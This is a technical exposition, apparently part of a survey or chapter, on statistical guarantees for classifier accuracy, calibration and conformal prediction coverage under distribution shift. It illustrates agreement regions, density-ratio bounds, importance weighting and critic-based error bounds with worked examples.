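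## Agreement among all the classifiers that fit the data

An assumption about how labels depend on inputs can let the training data determine the correct label even for an input far from every example. The gap τ cannot do this, because it is only an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs lie. Suppose the rule behind the true labels belongs to a known hypothesis class. A learner can then discard every classifier in the class that mislabels a training example. If all the remaining classifiers give a new input the same label, that label is correct, because the true rule is among them.

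Realizability is the assumption that some classifier in the hypothesis class is right on every input, both in training and in use. This strong assumption rules out mislabelled examples, conditional shifts and inputs that belong to no class. The agreement region is the set of inputs on which all classifiers that fit the training data give the same answer, and the disagreement region is the set of all other inputs.

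### Thresholds and intervals

Suppose the inputs are numbers and the hypothesis class consists of all classifiers that give label 0 to numbers below some threshold t and label 1 to the rest. The training examples lie between 0 and 5. Those up to 2 have label 0, those from 3 on have label 1, and none lie between 2 and 3. A classifier fits these data if t is above 2 and no higher than 3.

Every fitting threshold gives label 1 to the input 100, so a confidence of 1 is correct there, although the nearest example is 95 units away. The argument from two worlds does not apply, because no threshold gives label 1 to 5 and label 0 to 100. Only inputs between 2 and 3 are in doubt, which is a tenth of the inputs in use if those are uniform from 0 to 10. A classifier that outputs a class-1 probability of 0 below 2, 0.5 between 2 and 3, and 1 above 3 has an expected calibration error of at most 0.05 for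 those probabilities.

Widening the class to intervals, which give label 1 to the numbers from a to b and label 0 to all others, removes the guarantee at 100, although neither the data nor the distance has changed. The intervals from 2.5 to 6 and from 2.5 to 1,000 both fit the examples but disagree at 100. Between 0 and 10, the share of inputs in doubt rises from one tenth to six tenths, because everything above 5 is now uncertain. The answer at −100 is still certain, because an interval containing both −100 and 3 would also contain 2, which has label 0.

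Distance from the data therefore does not determine by itself whether a label is certain. With thresholds, the label at 2.5 is uncertain even though the nearest examples are only half a unit away, while the label at 100 is certain. A detector based on an assumed gap of τ = 1 would accept 2.5 and reject 100. The number of examples does not determine certainty either. The label at 2.5 would still be uncertain after a million more examples between 3 and 5. Labelling 2.5 itself would halve the disagreement region. For intervals, one example at 200 with label 1 would determine the label of every input from 3 to 200.

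### Carrying certainty from P to Q

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that, for each input, either give a label guaranteed to be correct or abstain. It proves that, under realizability, the agreement region is the largest set of inputs on which such a guarantee is possible. If two classifiers that fit the data disagree about an input, either could be the true rule, so no learner can guarantee a label. To check an input, one can add it to the training data with label 0 and look for a classifier that fits, then repeat with label 1. If only one attempt succeeds, the input is in the agreement region.

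The guarantee holds for each input separately, so it survives any change in the distribution of inputs. The change affects only how many inputs fall in the region. To measure this, Balcan and colleagues take all classifiers in the class that disagree with the true rule on at most a share r of P. Let D(r) be the set of inputs on which at least one of them differs from the true rule. The disagreement coefficient from P to Q is

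Θ(ε) = the largest value of Q(D(r)) / r over all r > ε

Suppose the hypothesis class has VC dimension d, and the learner has at least (c/ε²)(d + ln(1/δ)) examples, where c is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits them all disagrees with the true rule on at most a share ε of P. The disagreement region then lies inside D(ε). On average over training sets, the share of inputs from Q on which the learner can guarantee its answer is therefore at least

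1 − Θ(ε) · ε − δ

In one example, P is uniform from −0.5 to 0.5, Q is uniform from −1 to 1, and the true threshold is 0. Thresholds that disagree with the true one on at most a share r of P lie between −r and r. This interval has probability r under Q and 2r under P, so the coefficient is 1 under Q and 2 under P. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed share is 94% under Q and 89% under P. Certainty is more common under Q because the shift moves inputs away from the boundary.

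A shift can leave the coefficient unchanged even when the supports of P and Q are disjoint. Let P be uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and Q on a sphere of radius 2 with the same centre, and let the class consist of linear separators, whose flat boundaries here pass through the centre. Doubling a point's distance from the centre never moves it across such a boundary, so the coefficient is the same as with no shift. General measures of distance between distributions do not capture this. The total variation distance, for example, takes its maximum value of 1 whenever two supports are disjoint.

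For linear separators and a family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian, Balcan and colleagues bound the coefficient Θ(ε) by roughly the square root of the number of dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor. As the number of dimensions grows, keeping Θ(ε) · ε constant therefore requires a smaller ε, and the number of training examples sufficient for certainty grows with about the square of the number of dimensions.

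If some labels are wrong, the learner can keep every classifier whose training error is at most ν and guarantee only the answers on which all of these agree. Suppose that 60 of 100 training examples have label 0, 40 have label 1 and ν is 0.05. A threshold above 100 would get all 40 wrong, so it is ruled out and the remaining classifiers still agree at 100. If only four examples had label 1, the same threshold would make four mistakes, which is within the tolerance, and the classifiers would disagree at 100. The guarantee is also weaker than before, because it ensures only that the answer matches every classifier with a low training error, and such a classifier can be wrong on up to 5% of the training examples and on a much larger share of Q.

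Agreement does not limit confidence on inputs from outside the task. If the reading of 100 comes from a broken sensor, every threshold that fits the data still gives it label 1, and the classifier reports a confidence of 1.

### Inspecting new inputs before answering

Whether most inputs in use fall in the agreement region depends on Q, and unlabelled inputs from Q are often cheap to collect. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner inspect such inputs before it commits itself. It receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and then either refuses or returns a classifier. It must meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

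- Soundness: if it returns a classifier, the classifier's error under Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it does not refuse.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always refusing, which would be as useless as always answering 1/K. The definition does not restrict how the inputs in Q are distributed.

In the threshold example, the learner can count how many new inputs fall between 2 and 3. If the inputs are uniform from 0 to 10, about a tenth do, so a learner with ε = 0.05 refuses to certify the classifier. If they all lie between 50 and 150, none do, so the learner certifies it. A certificate also limits the calibration gap on average. With ε = 0.1, accuracy is between 0.9 and 1, so a classifier that reports 0.95 for every answer is off by at most 0.05, although all the errors could still fall on one small group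 of inputs.

Counting works well for linear separators through the origin when the training inputs are Gaussian. For other linear separators, the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the dimension. The boundary may be so far from the origin that one label almost never appears, and the boundary then cannot be located from the data. In such cases, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of a few input coordinates. If the moments of the new inputs match those expected under P, the rare label must also be rare among the new inputs, so always predicting the common label is safe.

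Moment matching also works for decision trees and small logical formulas. Each of these classifiers lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average under P. The average squared difference between the polynomials depends only on the distribution's moments. If the moments of P and Q match, the polynomials are also close under Q, so the classifier stays close to both of them on average there.

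The fast methods all require the training inputs to follow a known kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, for arbitrary training distributions, certifying linear separators is at least as hard as learning formulas made of ORs of ANDs, a long-standing open problem. They also show that the requirement becomes unnecessary if the learner may choose inputs and request their labels before it sees any inputs from Q. Both results concern computing time. With unlimited time, older methods can issue certificates from a moderate number of examples without the requirement.

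A learner that meets the definition may also refuse after a harmless shift, because completeness only requires it to accept when the training and test distributions are identical. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a more tolerant version, in which the learner builds a rule for rejecting individual inputs and decides whether to refuse based on how many of the new inputs the rule rejects.

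*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient certificates for classes of neural networks. The networks predict numbers, so the certificate limits squared error. The training inputs must either be bounded and satisfy a condition on their moments, or have sufficiently rare extreme values. The new inputs can have any distribution, though their true values must not be too extreme. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units, bounded inputs and bounded weights, computing time grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions and the required accuracy.

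For deeper and more general networks, the limit on computing time is far less useful because it contains a factor of 2 raised to a power of about k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 40,000, apart from constants and logarithms. The method also fits and certifies a kind of polynomial that does nearly as well as the best network in the class, rather than certifying a network that an engineer has already trained.

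### One critic in place of the whole class

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) bound the error of an existing network on Q by searching for a second classifier, the critic, that agrees with the network on inputs from P but disagrees with it on unlabelled inputs from Q. The search maximises the disagreement discrepancy, which is the share of Q on which the two classifiers disagree minus the share of P on which they disagree.

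If the critic were the true rule, its disagreements with the network would be the network's errors. The network's error under Q is always exactly its error under P plus its discrepancy with the true rule. The true rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that its discrepancy is no larger than that of the critic they find. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error under Q is then at most

(error on P) + (discrepancy with the critic) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_P · n_Q))

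where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of held-out inputs from P and Q. Suppose a network has an error of 5% on P, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of P and 22% of Q. With 10,000 inputs from each and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.034 and the bound is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.034 = 0.284. Accuracy is therefore at least 0.716, and an average confidence of 0.95 could be too high by as much as 0.234.

The critics are linear classifiers that receive either the network's last-layer features or only its logits. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bounds on 11 image datasets, with shifts that included corrupted photographs, satellite images and medical images. They compared the bounds with methods that estimate accuracy from the network's confidence after temperature scaling. The simplest uses average confidence. Another, average thresholded confidence, uses the fraction of examples whose confidence exceeds a threshold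 chosen on data from P. The table shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The last column covers domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network towards features that look the same for P and Q, and the column before it covers all other training methods. The average distance between predicted and true error also excludes domain-adversarial training.

| Method | Average distance (percentage points) | Held, other training | Held, domain-adversarial |
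|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |

Average confidence was too high in 88% of cases, whereas an estimate could reasonably be too high in about half. Networks calibrated on P were therefore usually overconfident on Q. The critic on logits failed in 1.1% of cases, close to the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows. However, using a critic gave looser predictions, especially with the full features.

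Rosenfeld and Garg expected the failures under domain-adversarial training. When a critic has a large discrepancy, whether it agrees with the network on an input is a good indicator of whether that input came from P or Q. Domain-adversarial training removes differences between P and Q from the features, so it also removes the critic's means of disagreeing. The bound then becomes too low, because it falls even if the true labels are no easier to predict.

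Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption about the true rule is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular network fail, whereas the critic is trained to do so. This is plausible for photographs, and the experiments support it, but they cannot show that the assumption will hold for the next shift.

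Finding the worst critic is also difficult because training needs a smooth substitute for counting disagreements. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the substitutes in use can produce a critic whose discrepancy is below the true maximum, even with unlimited data. Training with their corrected substitute produced a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the cases they tested, so some earlier bounds were lower than they should have been.

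A critic can also make the bound too pessimistic. Where P and Q overlap, it has to agree with the network on inputs from P and disagree with it on similar inputs from Q. Mishra and Liu (2025) find in *ODD* that it then disagrees more than necessary. They get tighter bounds by giving less weight to new inputs that resemble training inputs, but they have to assume that in the overlap the network errs no more often on Q than on P.

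### If the true rule is outside the class

Nobody training a classifier on photographs or medical records knows that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class (realizability), and a perfect fit to the data does not prove it. Suppose the true label is 1 only for inputs from 3 to 50, but the learner assumes it is 1 for all inputs above some threshold. The training examples, which lie between 0 and 5, fit a threshold perfectly. If every input after deployment is 100, a learner that relies on realizability certifies zero error and reports a confidence of 1, but every answer is wrong.

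The usual measure of this danger is the joint error λ, the lowest sum of training error and error in use that any single classifier in the class achieves. Suppose 40% of the training examples have label 1. A threshold above 100 classifies the new inputs correctly but misclassifies those 40%, while thresholds that fit the training data misclassify every new input, so λ is 0.4. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner in their model can guarantee an error much smaller than λ.

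*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a way to certify a classifier without assuming realizability. For each classifier f in the class, the method subtracts f's training error from the share of new inputs on which f and the chosen classifier disagree. The largest difference is the shift multiaccuracy error, and the chosen classifier's error in use is at most this value plus λ. A threshold that fits the training data disagrees at 100 with every threshold above 100. Those higher thresholds have a training error of at least 0.4, so the fitting threshold's shift multiaccuracy error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Adding λ = 0.4 gives 1, which is the actual error.

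The learner can calculate the 0.6 without labels from Q. Even the best randomized classifier cannot guarantee an error below 0.3, so a learner that requires an error of at most 0.1 has to refuse. Refusing is right if the true rule is an interval, but the data would be the same if the true rule were a threshold, and the learner would still refuse. Without realizability, the learner can no longer be certain at 100.

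When the learner accepts, its error is at most λ + ε. Earlier guarantees also added the lowest training error in the class. If that error is 0.05 and λ is 0.1, the limit falls from 0.15 + ε to 0.1 + ε. Stavropoulos acknowledges that λ generally cannot be estimated without labels from Q.

### If the class can fit almost anything

A larger hypothesis class is more likely to contain the true rule, but the classifiers in it that fit the data agree on fewer inputs. If the class contains every possible classifier, the argument from two worlds applies to every input outside the training set, and the agreement region contains only the training inputs. A neural network large enough to fit arbitrary labels comes close to this extreme.

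Stavropoulos bounds the number of samples a learner needs to issue certificates using the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random labels on m inputs. The complexity is 1 if they can always fit the labels perfectly and close to 0 if they do hardly better than chance. If it is below ε, a learner can issue certificates with a number of samples proportional to m, times a factor that depends on ε and δ. If it is above a certain multiple of ε, every learner needs at least on the order of √m samples, under mild conditions on the class. This holds even when the true rule belongs to the class, so enlarging the class to make realizability more plausible requires more data.

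Ordinary training produces networks that fit the data but differ from one another. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples typically gives networks with nearly the same overall performance, but *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that these networks can disagree on individual inputs. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes the same problem for entire training pipelines, which can produce models that are indistinguishable in validation but behave differently in use.

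Ten trained networks may agree on a wrong answer, because they are a tiny sample of all the networks that fit the data and the same training method selected them. ReLU networks, for example, can share a mistake far from the data. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to efficiently compute the region where all neural networks that fit the data agree.

Balcan and colleagues also consider smoothly curved boundaries, a case between flat and arbitrary ones. If the boundary is just smooth enough for their theorem, classifiers that disagree with the true rule on at most a share ε of P can leave a share of Q roughly proportional to √ε in doubt. For ε = 0.01, that share is about a tenth, times a constant. Unlike the example with two spheres, the theorem also requires the density of Q to be at most a fixed multiple of the density of P at every point, so Q has no inputs in regions where P has none.

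## Overlap between training inputs and later inputs

The theorem on smooth boundaries holds only if no input is much more common in use than in training. This requirement is called overlap. Under covariate shift, overlap also gives a guarantee by itself, and the hypothesis class no longer has to contain the true rule.

### A bound from the density ratio

P and Q overlap if there is a finite number B such that the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is at most B for every input x. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, hard inputs become three times as common and easy ones a third as common, so B = 3.

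Suppose there are two classes. Let η(x) be the true probability that an input x belongs to class 1, and let p(x) be the classifier's predicted probability.

1. The average error in the stated probabilities on Q is the sum of Q(x) · |p(x) − η(x)| over all inputs.
2. Since Q(x) = w(x) · P(x), this equals the sum of P(x) · w(x) · |p(x) − η(x)|. Under covariate shift, η(x) is the same for P and Q.
3. Since w(x) is at most B, the sum is at most B times the sum of P(x) · |p(x) − η(x)|, which is the average error on P.

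Suppose no input is more than B times as common under the later distribution Q as under the training distribution P. If the average error on P is 0.02 and B = 3, the average error on Q is at most 0.06. It reaches 0.06 when all the error falls on inputs that become exactly three times as common. With B = 50, the bound is 1, which any predicted probabilities would satisfy. If Q produces inputs that have zero probability under P, no finite B exists, and the two-worlds argument applies to those inputs.

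The bound also limits the calibration gap on Q, because that gap can't exceed the average error. The gap compares averages over all inputs that receive the same output, so errors in opposite directions cancel. But good calibration on P is not enough to make the bound small. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the classifier reports a confidence of 0.9 for answers whose true chance of being right is 1 or 0.6. The errors are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.15 on P although the calibration gap there is zero. The bound for Q is three times that average, or 0.45, while the actual average error on Q is 0.25 and the calibration gap is 0.2. Calculating the 0.15 requires knowing which inputs are hard.

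Error rates are easier to measure, and the same three steps apply to them. With B = 3, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs from P is wrong on at most 3% of inputs from Q. If 0.2% of inputs from P get a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95, at most 0.6% of inputs from Q do. Overlap comes closest to a confidence ceiling by limiting how often confident mistakes occur, but the confidence on any single input can still be 1.

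### Collecting data to keep B small

B depends on Q, but an engineer can limit it in advance by choosing what to collect. Suppose 1% of the training photographs and all of the photographs in use were taken at night. If night-time photographs are otherwise alike in training and use, B is 100. Raising their share of the training data to 25% reduces B to 4. More generally, if the training data contain N kinds of input in equal shares, no later mix of those kinds can have a density ratio above N. With ten kinds and an error rate of 1% on P, the error rate is at most 10% on every such mix, so the engineer does not need to know the later mix in advance.

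But the number of kinds of input doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Suppose ten such features, such as night, rain and a dirty lens, are independent and equally balanced in training. If every later input has the same combination of features, the ratio for that combination is 2^10 = 1,024. A classifier with a 1% error rate on P could then be wrong on every later input.

For continuous inputs, B can be infinite even after a mild shift. When a bell curve of width 1 moves its centre from −0.5 to 0.5, the density ratio at x is exactly e^x. It is 20 at x = 3 and 148 at x = 5, and it has no upper limit, although most of the two curves coincide. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that a weaker condition is often enough, namely that the average of w(x)² over P is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on Q is then at most

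√(average of w(x)² on P) · √(average squared error on P)

For the two bell curves, the first factor is √e, or about 1.65. If the root-mean-square error on P is 0.05, the average error on Q is at most about 0.082. Extreme ratios add little to this bound if they are rare enough.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting tries to correct for a shift rather than bound the damage from it. It multiplies the contribution of each labelled example from P by w(x), so that the weighted sample resembles Q. In the running example, each of the 750 easy examples gets a weight of 1/3 and each of the 250 hard ones a weight of 3. The classifier is right on all 750 easy examples and 150 of the hard ones, which now count as 250 + 450 = 700 out of a weighted total of 1,000. It can therefore lower its confidence from 0.9 to the correct value, 0.7, without any labels from Q.

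The correction is right on average, but it can vary widely from sample to sample. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) recommends as a warning sign. The 1,000 examples above have an effective sample size of 429. If instead one example had a weight of 500 and the other 999 had a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size would be 4, and the label of that one example would decide half of the estimate.

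Cortes and colleagues put limits on the resulting error. For one fixed classifier and m labelled examples, the weighted estimate of its error rate on Q is, with probability at least 1 − δ, off by at most

B · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.04 if there is no shift, 0.13 if B = 3 and 2.1 if B = 50. A second bound uses both B and the average of w(x)². If B is 50 but that average is only 3, the true error rate exceeds the estimate by at most 0.23. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with the average of w(x)², so better proofs could not remove the dependence on it.

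In one of their examples, P and Q are bell curves with the same centre, but Q is ten times as wide. The most extreme point in a sample of m examples from P then gets a weight of roughly m^0.99, which is almost the sample size. They also trained linear classifiers with importance weights on a two-dimensional task. When the clusters of training points were 0.3 times as wide as the clusters of later inputs, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples, but learning succeeded when they were 0.75 times as wide. In theory, the average squared weight becomes finite when the training clusters are about 0.71 times as wide as the later ones.

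The usual remedy is to cap the weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) both use versions of this method and prove guarantees for them. A cap reduces the variation but introduces a bias. In the running example, capping the weights at 2 changes the estimated accuracy from 0.70 to 550/750 = 0.73. A higher cap reduces the bias but increases the variation.

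In practice, engineers also have to estimate the ratio, for example by training a second classifier to tell unlabelled inputs from Q apart from inputs from P. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 0.75 probability of coming from Q, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Small errors in the probability change the ratio most when it is large. For example, a probability of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, while 0.995 gives 199.

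### Overlap without calibration, and the reverse

The running example shows that overlap does not preserve calibration. B is only 3, yet the gap at a confidence of 0.9 grows from 0 to 0.2. Dong and colleagues proved that the observed label frequencies stay the same exactly when the average of η(x) over the inputs with a given output s is the same under P and Q, a condition they call expectation consistency. If η(x) is the chance that the answer to x is right, the two averages at a confidence of 0.9 are 0.9 and 0.7 in the running example, so the condition fails. It holds in their example of the shifted bell curve, where the density ratio has no upper limit, so neither overlap nor expectation consistency implies the other.

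A classifier that outputs the true probability for every input satisfies the condition under every covariate shift, since all inputs with output s then have η(x) = s. A classifier that gives the same confidence to inputs with different true probabilities can fail it, because a shift can change the proportions of those inputs. Calibrating easy and hard inputs separately would prevent this, which is the idea behind calibration within groups.

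Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss. They sort the classifier's outputs into bins, and the loss penalises any difference within a bin between the average of η(x) over training inputs and its average over unlabelled inputs from Q. Because η(x) is unknown, an extra output layer estimates it from the labelled training data. On inputs unlike the training data, that layer's estimates can be as wrong as the classifier's.

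The experiment tested the loss on digits from three collections, training LeNet-5, a small network, on two and testing it on the third. The table shows the network's expected calibration error. TransCal is a calibration method based on importance weighting, and the results in the last row use labels from the new distribution.

| Method | Tested on handwritten digits (MNIST) | Tested on house numbers |
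|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.3% | 61.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 27.7% | 61.3% |
| TransCal | 26.9% | 63.7% |
| Expectation consistency loss | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Calibration with new labels | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Importance weighting hardly helps when a classifier trained on handwritten digits is applied to photographs of house numbers. The training data contain almost nothing like these photographs, so the density ratios are probably enormous. The new loss removes about two thirds of the error without labels, but the remaining error of 21.5% is still far too high for anyone who relies on the classifier's confidence.

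### Prediction sets and their coverage

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label with a confidence. Its coverage is the probability that the set contains the right label. A method with a stated coverage of 90% assigns every input's set the same 0.9 probability of containing the right label, so if actual coverage falls below 90%, the shortfall is a calibration gap in that probability. The most common form of the method has three steps.

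1. Hold out n labelled examples and give each a score for how badly its label fits, for instance one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the right label.
2. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th score.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than that threshold.

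If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, it contains the first two labels. When the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9. This holds however bad the classifier is, although a worse classifier produces larger sets.

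After a shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent examples, coverage falls by at most twice the average distance between the distribution of a calibration example and that of the new example. If the distance is 0.03 for each calibration example, a nominal coverage of 90% is still at least 84%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that the factor of two is unnecessary when all the calibration examples share one distribution, so coverage is then at least 87%.

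This bound does not assume overlap or covariate shift, because the distance compares whole distributions of inputs and labels, but it is informative only for small shifts. In the running example, a set containing just the classifier's answer covers the true label 90% of the time on P and 70% on Q. The distance between the mixes of easy and hard inputs is 0.5, so the bound guarantees only 40% coverage on Q.

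Barber and colleagues also let engineers give less weight to calibration data that they trust less. Suppose half of the examples are old, with a distance of 0.1, and half are recent, with a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage is 90% − 2 · 5.5% = 79%. If the old examples get no weight, the guarantee rises to 88%, though the threshold is then computed from half as many scores. The engineer has to choose the weights in advance by judging which data resemble future inputs.

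Coverage depends on the data only through the scores. Day and night photographs can be entirely different as images, with a distance of 1, but coverage still holds if the scores of the correct labels have the same distribution in both. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by comparing the shares of scores below each threshold in the two distributions. Measuring those shares on Q requires labelled examples from Q.

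### Prediction sets with importance weights

Importance weighting restores the stated coverage under covariate shift if the density ratio w(x) is known. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration score by w(x) and raise the threshold until the scores below it carry a share 1 − α of the total weight. They include the new input's weight in the total and treat its unknown score as infinite.

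Where overlap is poor, weighted conformal prediction may output every label. Suppose the weights of 1,000 calibration examples add up to 1,000, and α = 0.1. A new input with a density ratio above about 111 then carries more than a tenth of the total weight, including its own, so no finite threshold is high enough. The resulting set is uninformative but contains the true label, whereas an ordinary classifier might have given one label with a confidence of 0.99.

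The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of sets that miss the right label exceeds α by at most

(√(2B ln(4/δ)) + 2C) · √(B/m)

where m is the number of calibration examples and C is a constant. For B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the part without C is 0.28 with 1,000 examples and 0.028 with 100,000. For large B, the excess grows roughly in proportion to B/√m, so doubling B requires about four times as many examples for the same guarantee. In their simulations on four datasets, weighting made coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that some of this cost is unavoidable. Its lower bound depends on the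 average squared ratio minus one, which is 1.33 in the running example.

Another method keeps each calibration example with probability w(x)/B and discards the rest, so that the remaining examples follow Q exactly. On average, it keeps only one example in B. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, weight the losses instead. In their tests, this missed fewer frauds in simulated fraud detection and gave smaller prediction sets in image classification.

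*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that for some simple models of the ratio, coverage can vary less with estimated weights than with the true ones, provided the sample used to estimate the ratio includes the calibration inputs. The result is for large samples and assumes that the model of the ratio is correct.

### Small movements instead of overlap

Many shifts change every input slightly. If a new camera makes each photograph a little brighter, the new images may never occur under P, so B is infinite and the total variation distance is 1. A classifier that responds smoothly to brightness could still be almost as reliable as before.

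Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, give a bound for this case. Their score is the negative of the margin, where the margin is the logit of the label in question minus the highest other logit. Three quantities enter the bound:

- C_s is the highest density of the scores on the source data, which measures how tightly they are packed.
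- L is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs.
- ρ is the size of the shift, defined so that one can pair the inputs of each class under P with those under Q without any pair lying farther apart than ρ.

The class shares must stay the same. Coverage then changes by at most

min(1, C_s · L · ρ)

Moving an input by at most ρ changes its score by at most L · ρ. Coverage changes only if scores cross the threshold, and at most a share C_s · L · ρ of the source scores are close enough to cross it. With C_s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, coverage that starts at 90% stays at or above 85% if L = 2, but could fall to 40% if L = 20.

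Only ρ depends on the data alone, both old and new. L depends on the classifier, and C_s depends on both the classifier and the source data. L and C_s mean little separately, because doubling all the logits doubles L and halves C_s, which leaves the bound unchanged. An engineer who collects training data may be able to make ρ small, for example by including photographs from many cameras, but has to get its value from knowledge of the cameras.

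Siahkali and colleagues calibrated prediction sets for 80% coverage on ordinary images, then changed the images' appearance and added noise. On CIFAR-10, coverage fell to 75.9% with weak noise, 51.5% with medium noise and 30.0% with strong noise. They propose recalibrating on the new inputs, using the classifier's own predictions as labels and replacing the uncertain ones with random labels. With medium noise, this raised coverage to 90.9%, with an average of 3.8 labels per set. Calibrating with true labels from the new images gave 79.8% coverage with only 2.3 labels per set. On heavily altered handwritten digits, the proposed method reached only 52.5% coverage.

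### When the relation between inputs and labels changes

Conditional shift is difficult for every method based on density ratios of inputs, because those ratios do not depend on the labels. When the office in the earlier example starts to count newsletters as spam, the density ratio and all the importance weights stay at 1, but a classifier that assigns 0.99 to "not spam" for a newsletter is now always wrong. A learner that checks unlabelled messages before deciding whether to make predictions would also fail to detect the change.

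If the joint ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y) has a finite bound, the error rate on Q is at most that bound times the error rate on P. But if one newsletter in 1,000 carried the label "spam" in training and all newsletters do now, the joint ratio for newsletters labelled "spam" is 1,000. If none carried that label in training, the ratio has no finite bound. Unlabelled inputs are not enough to tell these cases apart.

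*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding limit for prediction sets that should cover each class separately. Average coverage can be high even when coverage of a rare class is low. For example, if a tenth of inputs belong to the rare class, sets that cover 9% of that class and 99% of the other inputs have an average coverage of 90%.

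Their proof compares two possible new distributions with the same inputs. Suppose a classifier recognises a disease easily on typical scans but gives it a low probability on atypical ones. In the first distribution, only typical scans show the disease, so a low threshold is enough. In the second, some atypical scans show it too, so the threshold must be higher. Labelled data from P and any number of unlabelled scans from Q look the same in both cases, so a method without labels from Q must produce the same sets. If those sets cover the disease in the second case, they include it unnecessarily on atypical scans in the first. Without new labels, no method can therefore guarantee coverage for each class with sets no larger than necessary, although outputting every label would always cover every class. The result does not apply if the shift is known to be a covariate shift, a label shift or one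 with a bounded joint ratio.

The number of labels required is moderate for common classes. In Han and colleagues' method, each class needs at least

ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1 − α)

labelled examples from Q, rounded up, before it gets a finite threshold. For 60 classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 74 per class, or 4,440 in total. More accurate thresholds need more, in proportion to ln(K)/ε² per class for an accuracy of ε. If a class makes up one input in 1,000, finding 74 examples of it means labelling about 74,000 inputs chosen at random.

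Han and colleagues calibrated prediction sets to a nominal coverage of 90% using only source data, with either one threshold for all classes or a separate threshold for each class. The table shows how these sets behaved under real shifts.

| Shift | Overall coverage, one threshold | Weakest class, one threshold | Weakest class, separate thresholds | Labels per set, one → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
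| Human actions, new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Human actions, different dataset | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Photographs, corrupted | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to real images | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to real images | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

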